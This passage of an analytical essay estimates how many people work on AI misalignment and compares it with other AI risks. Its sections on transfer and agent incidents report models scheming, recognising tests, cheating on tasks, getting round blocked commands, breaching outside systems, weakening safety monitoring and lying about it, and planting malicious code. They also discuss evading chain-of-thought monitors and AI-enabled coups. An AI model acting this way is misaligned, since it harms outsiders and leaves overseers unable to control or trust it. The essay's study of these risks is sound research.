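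Safeguarded AI has more people than the other four together, and it no longer plans to build the system that put it in this group. Its staff may also have shrunk since the change. McAleese's 604 technical researchers in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* apparently don't include it, so its 50 people have to be added to the whole field as well as to the theory groups:

> without Safeguarded AI: 31 to 40 people, and 31 ÷ 604 ≈ 5%, 40 ÷ 604 ≈ 7%
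>
> with Safeguarded AI: 81 to 90 people, and 81 ÷ 654 ≈ 12%, 90 ÷ 654 ≈ 14%

The lower range is the better estimate for late 2026. It leaves out CORAL's 5 to 10 occasional contributors, who would add only one or two full-time equivalents if each gave a fifth of their time. It also leaves out a larger group, which consists of everyone at Resolution, the debate researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic's scalable alignment team and the independent researchers. Nobody has published a count of these people. If including them tripled the total, it would be 93 to 120, or 15 to 20% of McAleese's field.

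Arb Research's estimates suggest that the four theory groups make up a smaller share of the field. Arb estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" do iterative alignment, which means nudging models towards better behaviour by optimising their output. Most of them work in post-training teams at AI companies, and McAleese counted only 85 safety researchers at the three leading companies. Adding the people he missed would bring the field to between 1,000 and 1,100 people, and the four theory groups would make up only 3 or 4%. But many people in post-training spend their time making models more useful, so counting all 500 as safety researchers is generous.

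Arb Research estimates that 10 to 50 people work on unlearning, a set of techniques for removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. Unlearning may therefore occupy about as many people as the four theory groups. The estimates for different research agendas can't be added up to get a total for the field, because the same people can appear under several agendas, according to the catalogue's *Methodology* page. The catalogue also relies on public information, and its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry.

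On 80,000 Hours' scale, a workforce of 31 to 40 people scores about 9 for neglectedness. The four groups would spend about $12 million a year if LawZero spread the $30 million it has raised across three years, which scores about 8. Theory gets the lower of the two scores, 8, compared with 6 for alignment as a whole and 8.4 for the entire field in 2016.

Resolution will change this quickly. If it spent $36 million a year, the lowest estimate of its budget, the score for theory would fall to about 6.6, although much of that money will go to experiments and computing. With 40 to 80 staff, it would also be at least as large as the four groups combined. Theory was far more neglected than the rest of alignment until mid-2026, but measured by spending, it may soon be only slightly more neglected.

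### Outside groups and present models

Many independent organisations also study current models, which limits how far they can offset the companies' focus on their own products. In McAleese's table, 100 full-time equivalents work at organisations that mainly do evaluations, about three times the number in the four theory groups. One of these organisations, Apollo Research, tests whether models deceive their developers. In July 2026 it assessed OpenAI's Sol model for deception, scheming and sabotage (Apollo Research, *Scheming research*).

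In November 2026 OpenAI brought four such groups inside the company: Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire, and the nonprofits METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use".

- Apollo Research is looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
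- METR is searching OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed. It also plans to test the monitoring system.
- Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce is reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward.

All four assessments fall under measuring and understanding misalignment, and they take up little of the field's time. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, or two person-years. If each of the other groups did as much, the total would be eight person-years, just over 1% of a year's work by McAleese's 604 researchers. These people specialise in testing models, so they might not do theory otherwise.

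Some of what they learn could also apply to later systems. Earlier joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI found that during reinforcement learning, models can increasingly favour what a grader rewards over what users ask for. Companies may well use the same training method on more capable models. Apollo Research is also studying whether models try to undermine the alignment of their successors, which matters most if AI systems take over more of AI development.

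How much outsiders can learn depends on their access. In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could see the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the groups, and that assessors could ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, welcomed the choice of groups and the investigations but thought the programme fell well short of Altman's promise.

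Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce staff get six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. The complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce may publish results only about released models. Outside researchers will therefore get no results on unreleased models, which may be the closest available to the more capable systems they worry about. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader access but have not settled the details.

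## Whether work on present models carries over

Christiano and the authors of *PSA* disagree mainly about how much of today's work will still help once AI systems are far more capable than people. Suppose, in round numbers, that 100 people work on methods meant to scale to superintelligence, and that 500 work on production alignment or on measuring and understanding misalignment. Write t for the share of the second group's work that carries over:

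> effective size of the field = 100 + 500t

The field has 600 people if all work on present models carries over and 100 if none does. By the k/R rule, a newcomer who works on methods meant to scale adds six times as much value in the smaller field.

Someone who gives each extreme a 50% chance should use a field size of about 171 rather than the average of 350, because a newcomer's value depends on 1/R, and the average of 1/100 and 1/600 is about 1/171. The chance that nothing carries over therefore has the larger effect on the estimate. That effect is weaker if k also differs between the two cases. If current methods fail on superintelligence, alignment is probably a harder problem, and each newcomer would make less progress on it.

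### The case for transfer

Work on present models could matter even if none of its methods would work on a superintelligence, because each generation of models could help people align the next. Leike, then at OpenAI, took this view in 2023. He said nobody knew how to align a system vastly smarter than people, but that aligning the successor to the current model was much easier.

Work on present models carries over only if each generation resembles the last. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's main team for existential risk, expects that it will. In an interview recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025, he said that capabilities had grown fairly smoothly with the computing power and labour that companies put in. He thinks this would remain true even if AI sped up its own development, although each step would then take much less time.

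Choices companies make now may also shape later systems. Shah and Farquhar give the example of the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. People can usually read it because models learned to reason from human writing, but careless training could make it unreadable. On hard problems a model needs to write its reasoning down, so a monitor that reads the text has a chance of spotting a harmful plan. Google DeepMind's researchers tested this and found that models struggled to evade monitors on tasks that required such reasoning. If companies keep the text readable, they may still have this advantage with much stronger models. Shah's median estimate is that the advantage will last another four or five years.

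The final step is that a model aligned well enough to do honest research can help align its successor. Shah and Farquhar also want to be ready for AI progress to speed up soon. If it does, near-future versions of Gemini would do the AI research themselves, and aligning them would be part of the main problem rather than practice for it.

Shah doubts that the cheating seen in current models is an early stage of something much worse. He told 80,000 Hours that companies may use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that last a week or a month, but not a year. He would expect this to produce models that grab a high score within that time, whereas taking over the world only makes sense for a far more ambitious goal. He accepts that short-term cheating might develop into long-term ambition, but he knows of no argument that it will do so by default.

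Leike's recent optimism comes from watching companies expand reinforcement learning. In *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls that nobody could be sure models would stay aligned, because the training might teach them to pursue their own goals and deceive people. The first results were worrying, since OpenAI's o1 and o3 often deceived or lied, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests. Leike nonetheless thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) partly supports him. It reports that, on several measures, models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but that this improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes.

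### The case against

Training can correct only the behaviour that a person or a program notices. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025), who leads alignment work at Anthropic, considers most current language models pretty well aligned. He has also written that if the only task were to train away behaviour problems that are easy to detect, alignment would be easy and he would not expect to fail at it. He thinks the actual problem is harder than that.

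Shah is more optimistic, but he too thinks that success with current systems "isn't really that much evidence" about future ones. He first worried about misalignment because people might be unable to follow a superhuman model's arguments, or even its way of thinking. Models don't yet pose that difficulty. His optimism comes from how he expects training to work and how much time he expects researchers to have to respond to problems, and hardly at all from how well today's models behave. Since optimists and pessimists agree that success with current systems is weak evidence, a good safety record for a current product should not raise anyone's estimate of t by much.

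Capable models can also recognise tests. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched will get the same test results as an aligned one. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Google DeepMind found that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised a test, because it treated the test as a measure of its strategic ability. The problem is hardest when a system becomes powerful enough to take over. Shah acknowledges that a misaligned system might do nothing suspicious until then, so alignment methods have to keep working past a point where nobody can safely test them.

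Human checking is the other weak point. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that researchers can reliably test their methods only on models weaker than people. Misalignment in these models is often easy to catch because they write down what they intend or act in obviously deceptive ways. Scalable oversight could help with stronger models, but it is part of the work of the 100 people in the formula, and its problems remain unsolved.

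Supporters of transfer reply that most branches of engineering grew by trial and error, with the theory coming later. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated attempts usually correct a science's mistakes. For example, physicists once widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. That mistake harmed nobody, but if researchers wrongly conclude that a very powerful system is safe, its developer may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

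The best argument that work on present models carries over is that, if capabilities grow gradually, companies will see weaker versions of most problems in systems that can't yet do irreparable damage. OpenAI is less sure that each step will be like the last. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, but acknowledges that such documentation will be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

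Even people who think current methods can succeed don't regard the work as finished. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Leike as saying that a solvable problem still needs people to "keep doing the work". Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher outside the frontier companies, thinks existential risk from misalignment depends heavily on how hard people try, and that international coordination and large investment in safety could bring it down to 7%.

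### Experiments on how far alignment training reaches

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train models out of scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal the developers didn't intend. They wrote principles against scheming and trained the models to read and reason about them before acting. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a summary of the work, reports that covert actions in controlled tests fell about thirtyfold in some models.

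That is a large effect, but a thirtyfold fall from one action in 10 still leaves one in 300. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested. Part of the fall may therefore have come from models behaving well because they recognised the test, and the researchers could not fully separate this from a real change in disposition.

Anthropic researchers found a different gap that year in a model that had learned to cheat in the kind of environments the company uses to train its products. Further safety training made the model behave well in chat, but it stayed misaligned in agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. This fits the case against transfer, because the improvement in one setting did not carry over to another. On an optimistic reading, the researchers noticed the gap, and companies that know about it can include agentic tasks in safety training.

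OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which compares Astra with the weaker Sol, gives the most detailed evidence in favour of transfer. OpenAI wrote two of the tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model could not have learned the answers. One test checked whether the model would retry a command that a second AI system had just blocked as unsafe, or get round the block. The other placed a barrier, such as an access restriction, in the middle of an office task.

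A third test imitated the conditions of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI gave the model extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target in the surrounding infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack. During training, OpenAI had penalised cheating in other tasks but had not built any exercises with planted targets. A fourth test let the model find a message board with instructions to do improper things, such as disclosing private information.

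| Test | What counted as failure | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked command | Retrying the command or getting round the block | 5% | 0% |
| Barrier in an office task | Looking for a way round it | 64% | 19% |
| Planted hacking target | Mounting a substantial attack on it | 55.4% | 0% |
| Message board | Following the improper instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Realistic office work | Unintended harm, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
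| Simulated coding work at OpenAI | A serious misbehaviour flag | 0.135% | 0.063% |

For the last row, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that employees had given its coding agent and had each model produce the next turn, while another AI system simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's. In one flagged case, an employee had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a running service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

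These results are evidence that alignment training can generalise to situations it didn't cover. They are weaker evidence that the same method works on a stronger model, because OpenAI changed its methods between Sol and Astra, from the choice of pretraining data to the grading of reinforcement learning. The improvement was also greatest in tests close to the known incident and much smaller in ordinary coding work. This pattern could mean that OpenAI was fixing problems one at a time without changing the disposition behind them.

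Halving the rate of misbehaviour may not reduce the total amount. If use of the model tripled at the same time, the number of serious flags would rise by 40%.

Outside testers got mixed results with the same model. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions said nothing about the internet, Astra went beyond the limits of the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. Among other things, it created fake identities and tried to slip malicious code into open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The institute found that Astra attacked at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026).

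Astra never attacked the planted target in OpenAI's hacking test, but it attacked outsiders in 12% of runs in a similar test by the institute. Whatever it learned about staying within bounds carried over to one new situation but not reliably to another. Astra often suspected that the institute's environment was a simulation, which may explain some of the attacks. But the head of the institute's alignment testing team pointed out that Astra also attacked targets it had called real.

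In Apollo Research's simulated research task on AI model welfare, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000, a rate about 200 times lower. Apollo did not regard such low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because it had only three days for testing and Astra often recognised the tests. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it was being evaluated in 50.6% of samples.

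OpenAI tried to rule out awareness of being tested as the explanation in its own coding simulation. It dropped every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this filter misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down. Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than Sol does, and it can do much harder tasks without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage without written reasoning has grown about tenfold.

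That finding also weakens one of the arguments for transfer. If models need less and less written reasoning for hard tasks, keeping the chain of thought readable will protect people for less time than Shah expected. OpenAI reports that misbehaviour is harder to detect from Astra's chain of thought than from Sol's. The company says it won't let detection get worse beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that alignment generalises.

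### Misbehaving agents and a shelved model

Experiments can be unrealistic, so it is important to check their results against the record of systems in use. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face while running with reduced safeguards, although nobody had told them to attack it. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

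According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. A few days later, the company described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

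Current methods failed in these cases. The models had gone through the alignment training that OpenAI then used, and they still broke into other people's systems. Jackson, who edits at the AI news site Transformer, adds that when agents got into Australian government medical data, the company seems to have waited weeks before telling officials. Across these episodes, the agents were trying hard to finish a task and treated restrictions as obstacles, which suggests a general tendency that training had not removed.

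They can also support the case for transfer. The damage was limited, and researchers got to study a dangerous tendency before models were capable of much worse. After the breach, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and used the time to improve isolation and monitoring and to strengthen alignment training. It then built the test with the planted target, and Astra passed. This is the process Shah expects, in which problems appear early and companies respond. But OpenAI responded only after outsiders had suffered a breach, so it was learning from an accident more than catching a problem in advance.

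GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of catching one. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. According to Jackson, Saachi Jain said that the model had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its task. OpenAI cancelled the release just before its annual developer conference, so the decision probably hurt the company somewhat.

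GPT-6.1 Astra did not hide its faults well enough to pass the tests. If models at this level could consistently recognise tests and fake good behaviour, it should have passed. This is mildly reassuring about today's tests, but we can infer little from it about models that are better at hiding their faults, because those would pass and be released.

The same case shows that progress in alignment is unreliable. Less than a month after OpenAI presented Astra as a significant step forward, the next version was worse. Shah had told Wiblin that a model's inclination to misbehave could change a lot between versions, because small differences in post-training can have large effects. On that view, one well-aligned model is weak evidence that its successor will be aligned, so the ability to detect and correct the problem has to carry over to each new version. OpenAI planned to keep the same base model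 and improve its alignment. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right decision but that no private company should make it, because competitors have strong reasons to release models that fail such tests. This also affects the count, because a method that catches misalignment protects people only if companies act on the result. That makes t depend partly on governance.

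### Handing alignment research to AI

The plan to have AI do alignment research is the most ambitious version of the case for transfer. In the version Bowkis and colleagues describe, people first confirm that an AI agent, Agent 0, isn't scheming. Copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers to align the more capable Agent 1 and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, Agent 1 joins the work on Agent 2, and so on. People do less of the research at each stage, until they mostly judge results and allocate resources, as a science funding agency does.

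If this works, today's production alignment could matter a great deal, because it would supply the trustworthy first agents. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a similar plan in 2023. Shah expects AI to speed up alignment research about as much as capabilities research, provided companies devote the computing power to it. He sees alignment research as looking at what goes wrong now, predicting what will go wrong with the next few models, and fixing it with fairly normal machine learning. On this view, an AI system that can do capabilities research should be able to do alignment research too.

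Bowkis and colleagues, who were all at the UK AI Security Institute, think alignment research differs importantly from capabilities research, where researchers can train a model, run a benchmark and see whether the score went up. Alignment researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these prove. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgement on it is systematically flawed.

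They argue that the plan could go wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Individual studies may contain unnoticed mistakes. Or each study may be sound within its stated uncertainty, but the researchers may still combine them badly because the studies share assumptions.

A small calculation shows how much the second problem can matter. Suppose that a new agent has a 50% chance of scheming, and that ten studies all give reassuring results. A study always reassures if the agent is harmless, and it wrongly reassures half the time if the agent is scheming. If the studies are independent:

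> chance of scheming = 0.5^10 ÷ (1 + 0.5^10) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, in which case they reassure whatever the agent is like:

> chance that all ten reassure if the agent is scheming = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.101
>
> chance of scheming = 0.101 ÷ 1.101 ≈ 9%

The risk is about 90 times higher, and a hundred more studies that make the same assumption would hardly reduce it. An automated programme could produce them quickly and make people more confident for no good reason.

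Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse with AI. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of one model share blind spots. AI systems also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Eventually the research may depend on arguments that no person can follow.

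Current models already make many errors of a simpler kind. On impossible programming tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People can still catch most of these errors. Outright sabotage looks like less of a problem for now, since the UK AI Security Institute found no cases of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted in a simulated AI company.

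Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on related tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of experiments, and hope that the skill extends to harder judgements. But nobody would know whether it had without a way to check those judgements. Developers could also use scalable oversight to break a judgement into easier parts. Existing methods have no good way to combine the parts when their uncertainties are linked, and some parts may be as hard to judge as the whole.

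Shah could be right about one part of the work, and Bowkis and colleagues about another. AI may soon run most alignment experiments, which have clear results, and still be a poor judge of whether those results together show that a system is safe. Under the plan, the field would then have plenty of experimental work but too few people who can make or check that judgement. Irving, one of the four who wrote the critique, still plans to use AI for part of the reasoning at Resolution, so the critique is better understood as a list of problems to solve first than as a case for giving up.

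### What would change the estimate

The evidence so far makes it hard to defend a value of t near zero, which would mean that better-aligned research agents and better tests contribute nothing to what comes after them. It is also hard to defend a value near one, because methods that still fail one hacking test in eight would have to work on systems nobody can check. At t = 0.5 the field in the example has 350 people, but that value of t is provisional and may need revising.

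Results from a model that cannot tell a test from real use would be the most informative. If such a model still behaved well on tests that outsiders wrote after its training, and monitoring found misbehaviour equally rare in real use, t should rise. t should rise further if a developer applied the same alignment method to a much more capable model and got equally good results, because the comparison between Sol and Astra could not show that.

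Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments relevant to human checking. One takes questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, and measures whether scalable oversight helps the non-experts answer correctly. In another, one team uses AI to hide errors in a body of research and a second team uses AI to find them. If the second team found nearly all the errors, the plan to automate alignment would look much safer. If it kept missing errors that changed the conclusion, people should put less trust in research that AI has produced and checked.

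Evidence against transfer could come from a serious incident with a model that had passed strong alignment tests, or from several more reversals like GPT-6.1 Astra's, especially if they became harder to fix as models improved. A further loss of readable reasoning would also count, unless researchers had found another way to see what a model is doing. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer must be able to show that it would detect any reasoning about subverting its control. Astra's results suggest that this is getting harder. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that capabilities have advanced faster than several of the practices used to oversee frontier systems.

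Some news that sounds important should change the estimate very little. A lower failure rate on tests that models recognise is ambiguous, as Apollo Research acknowledged in its work on Astra. The number of published incidents depends on how much companies use their agents, how closely they watch them and how willing they are to disclose what they find. The share of serious problems that developers catch before anyone outside is harmed would be a better guide, but companies would have to report the problems they catch in time and those they don't in the same way.

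## How misalignment compares with other AI risks and other global problems

Even if none of the work on present models carried over to superintelligence, the example in the previous section would still have 100 people working on misalignment. Some other severe risks from AI appear to have fewer. Misalignment would be uniquely neglected only if it got less attention than all of those risks. The figures for this comparison are poor. Most are a single organisation's guess, and some risks seem to have no published estimate at all.

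### Who works on the other AI risks

A coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the Oxford research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove that need. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. The head of an AI project could also give its systems, including robots that the army later uses, a secret loyalty. In *AI-enabled coups*, the forum post that introduced the report, one of its authors called the risk "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected".

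The best figures come from *Extreme power concentration*, in which 80,000 Hours reports that it knew of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations working on the risk, and even fewer working on it full time. As of September 2025 it knew of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. The field is young enough that its members disagree about what to prevent. According to *New 80k problem profile*, some experts mostly fear a takeover by the chief executive of an AI company, while others mostly fear one by a head of state.

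People could also lose influence without a coup or a disobedient AI system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the fact that economies and states currently depend on people. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so companies need people as both workers and customers. Governments need them as taxpayers. If AI does most of the work, institutions have less reason to serve human needs. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to a competitor that doesn't.

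Some remedies would only replace one form of the problem with another. If a state taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people could still buy what they need, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. They add that concerns about deliberate misuse and abrupt takeover by AI have motivated most work on existential risk.

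No one has counted the people working on gradual disempowerment. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* names three research organisations where people might work on it: the Czech group that led the paper on the subject, Forethought and Rethink Priorities. McAleese's table in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists them at 5, 8 and 5 full-time equivalents, a total of 18, but all three also study other things. The risk is also contested. 80,000 Hours is very unsure how likely it is, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

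AI systems can also fail together even when each works as its owner intended. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that share a goal but can't coordinate, agents that get into conflict because their owners' interests differ, and agents that collude when they should compete, for instance to keep prices high. Safety tests on one model at a time can miss these problems. For example, someone could split a cyberattack into steps that look harmless and have several models carry them out, even though each model passed its tests.

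Hammond and colleagues call these risks "systematically underappreciated and understudied". They blame this partly on how rare groups of advanced agents still were in early 2025, and partly on the many unsolved problems that even a single agent posed. McAleese's table lists 11 full-time equivalents for multi-agent alignment, 8 of them in computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's research group. It lists 2 for lock-in, the risk that a bad regime or set of values becomes permanent.

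Interest has grown since then. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a document on research priorities, has a section on infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. Its companion report makes multi-agent stability one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. This is evidence of attention, but it doesn't show that anyone is funded to do the work.

Misuse of AI for biological or cyber attacks is probably the least neglected of the other AI risks. Nobody seems to have published a count of the people who work on it, but frontier companies clearly employ many. Most of OpenAI's roughly 200 safety staff probably work on misuse and product safety, and Arb Research describes xAI's safety teams as nominally focused on misuse. Defenders can also draw on computer security and disease control, which companies and governments were funding long before they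 worried about AI. However, much of that work would do little against an attack that AI had made possible.

AI systems might have experiences that matter morally, in which case people could mistreat them on a vast scale. 80,000 Hours also sees a danger in giving them rights too readily, since they could soon outnumber people and dominate the world. In its 2026 ranking of problems, it says that "only a handful of people" work on how to avoid both mistakes. Anthropic has a model welfare team, and AI welfare is one of the Macroscopic foundation's three main interests. If a third of the $100 million that Macroscopic may give away in 2026 went to AI welfare, the topic would have about eight times as much funding as the only public grant round on power concentration offered.

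| Risk | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 604 technical FTEs in 2025, some of them on misuse | At least $90 million to $105 million a year outside the companies |
| Seizure of power by a small group | A few dozen in 2025, fewer of them full time | One public grant round of $4 million by September 2025, plus private money |
| Gradual loss of human influence | No estimate; 18 FTEs at three organisations that also do other work | No estimate |
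| Failures among many systems | No full estimate; 11 FTEs in McAleese's 2025 table | No estimate |
| AI-enabled biological attacks | No estimate | No separate estimate; under $10 billion a year for worst-case pandemics of every origin |
| AI-enabled cyber attacks | No estimate | No estimate |
| Welfare of AI systems | A handful in 2026 | No estimate |

### What the counts miss

McAleese looked for AI safety organisations, so his table covers misalignment much better than problems that other professions also study. Security engineers, economists who study automation and political scientists who study coups mostly work outside those organisations. Arb Research's catalogue has a similar limit because its compilers deliberately left out misuse, policy, resilience and AI rights. Misalignment has the most people in these two lists partly because the compilers were looking for people who work on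 it.

The figure of 11 for multi-agent work is certainly too low. McAleese's table omits the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report by Hammond and colleagues. That report has 44 authors, from universities, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere. If each of them spent one day a week on the subject, that would be almost 9 full-time equivalents, nearly as many as the whole category in the table.

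Power concentration is harder to correct for. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that many people in governments, courts, universities and civil society work to prevent it, but leaves them out because few of them focus on AI. Some of their work would surely help, since a court that can stop an unlawful order is useful whether soldiers or robots would have carried it out. But a constitutional lawyer who has never considered that an army's software might have a secret loyalty isn't working on the new part of the problem. Engineers who make products follow instructions also help indirectly with misalignment, so it would be unfair to count outsiders for only one of the two problems.

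By contrast, the 80,000 Hours figure of about 1,000 people working on alignment and control counts too many people. It rests on McAleese's total of 1,100, which includes 500 non-technical staff. Some of these staff work on the other risks, including the 8 at Forethought, so it is fairer to compare the few dozen people working on power concentration with the 604 technical researchers than with the full 1,000.

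With any of these corrections, misalignment is still far from the most neglected AI risk. It probably has more dedicated researchers than any other AI risk except misuse. Even if five times as many people work on gradual disempowerment and multi-agent failures as the table shows, far more work on misalignment.

### The case for concentrating on misalignment anyway

People who want most of the effort to stay on misalignment can accept all this and argue that the stakes are higher. The k/R rule shows how much higher they would need to be. Suppose that "a few dozen" means 36 people:

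> value of one more person = stakes × k ÷ R
>
> the two problems are equally good to work on when stakes × k is 604 ÷ 36 ≈ 17 times as large for misalignment

80,000 Hours ranks power-seeking AI and extreme power concentration almost level at the top of its list of core problems, and that ranking already accounts for neglectedness. If the two are nearly tied even though 17 times as many people work on misalignment as on power concentration, then misalignment must rate much higher on stakes, tractability or both.

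The stakes may differ greatly, since a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone, while a dictator with enormous wealth might let most people live comfortably. Critics reply that an AI-enabled dictatorship could be almost as permanent as extinction. AI systems could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death, and strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did all the work and fighting. Kulveit and colleagues argue that gradual disempowerment could also end in extinction. To get a factor of 17 from the stakes alone, one has to argue that takeover by AI is much more likely than takeover by people, or that extinction is much worse than permanent dictatorship. Neither view is unreasonable.

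The defenders have a stronger argument on tractability. 80,000 Hours can't yet tell how solvable power concentration is, because so few people have tried anything, and it warns that clumsy work could backfire. Publicity about how to seize power might give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble, and closer government oversight of AI companies could make a coup by a chief executive harder but one by officials easier. 80,000 Hours therefore advises most people to bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. In this situation, k/R overstates the value of joining a tiny field. These concerns count against sending hundreds of newcomers into the field at once, but they are a poor reason to keep away someone well suited to the work.

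Another defence is that a misaligned system could undo progress on everything else. Constitutional safeguards and redistribution schemes are worthless if AI takes control from the people who run them. A commenter under *AI-enabled coups* argues that coups add to this danger. Someone who uses AI to seize a country has to trust it with the power to do so, and can't easily have other people keep it in check. A misaligned system could then keep that power for itself. In discussing gradual disempowerment, 80,000 Hours mentions the related objection that advanced systems will help people deal with that risk if they avoid the other risks from AI.

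This would be a convincing reason to solve alignment first if alignment were enough, or if work on the other problems could wait. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it is not enough, because the economy could stop serving people even if every AI system followed its instructions. Good advice from an aligned system would also come too late if people had already lost the power to act on it. Hammond and colleagues point out that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can produce disastrous results together.

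Solving alignment could even make a coup more likely. 80,000 Hours notes that people who want power may hesitate to use AI if they fear that it will turn on them. An AI system that reliably does what its developers intend removes that fear, even for developers who want to take over a country. The commenter's argument also implies that if coups give misaligned systems a route to power, preventing coups makes misalignment less dangerous.

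Aligning single AI systems partly depends on work on interacting ones. In debate, for example, the judge learns nothing if the two AI systems collude. Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of whether such oversight schemes can withstand collusion. These studies belong to one of the smallest fields in the table, but their results would help the largest field.

Because the problems overlap, some researchers count towards more than one. An alignment audit can reveal both unintended goals and deliberately planted loyalties, so it helps against both misalignment and coups. Power concentration is therefore somewhat less neglected than one would think from the few dozen people working on it. An auditor who moves from one problem to the other may do much the same work but look for different failures.

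The remaining defence is that a field can grow a lot and still be too small. 80,000 Hours holds this view of AI risks in general, and it is plausible for misalignment, since nobody knows how much research the problem needs. Critics can accept this view without changing their conclusion. If 604 people are too few for one severe risk, 36 are probably too few for another. The shortage is a reason to bring more people into AI safety as a whole, but it doesn't show which problem they should work on.

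### Pandemics, climate change and large scientific projects

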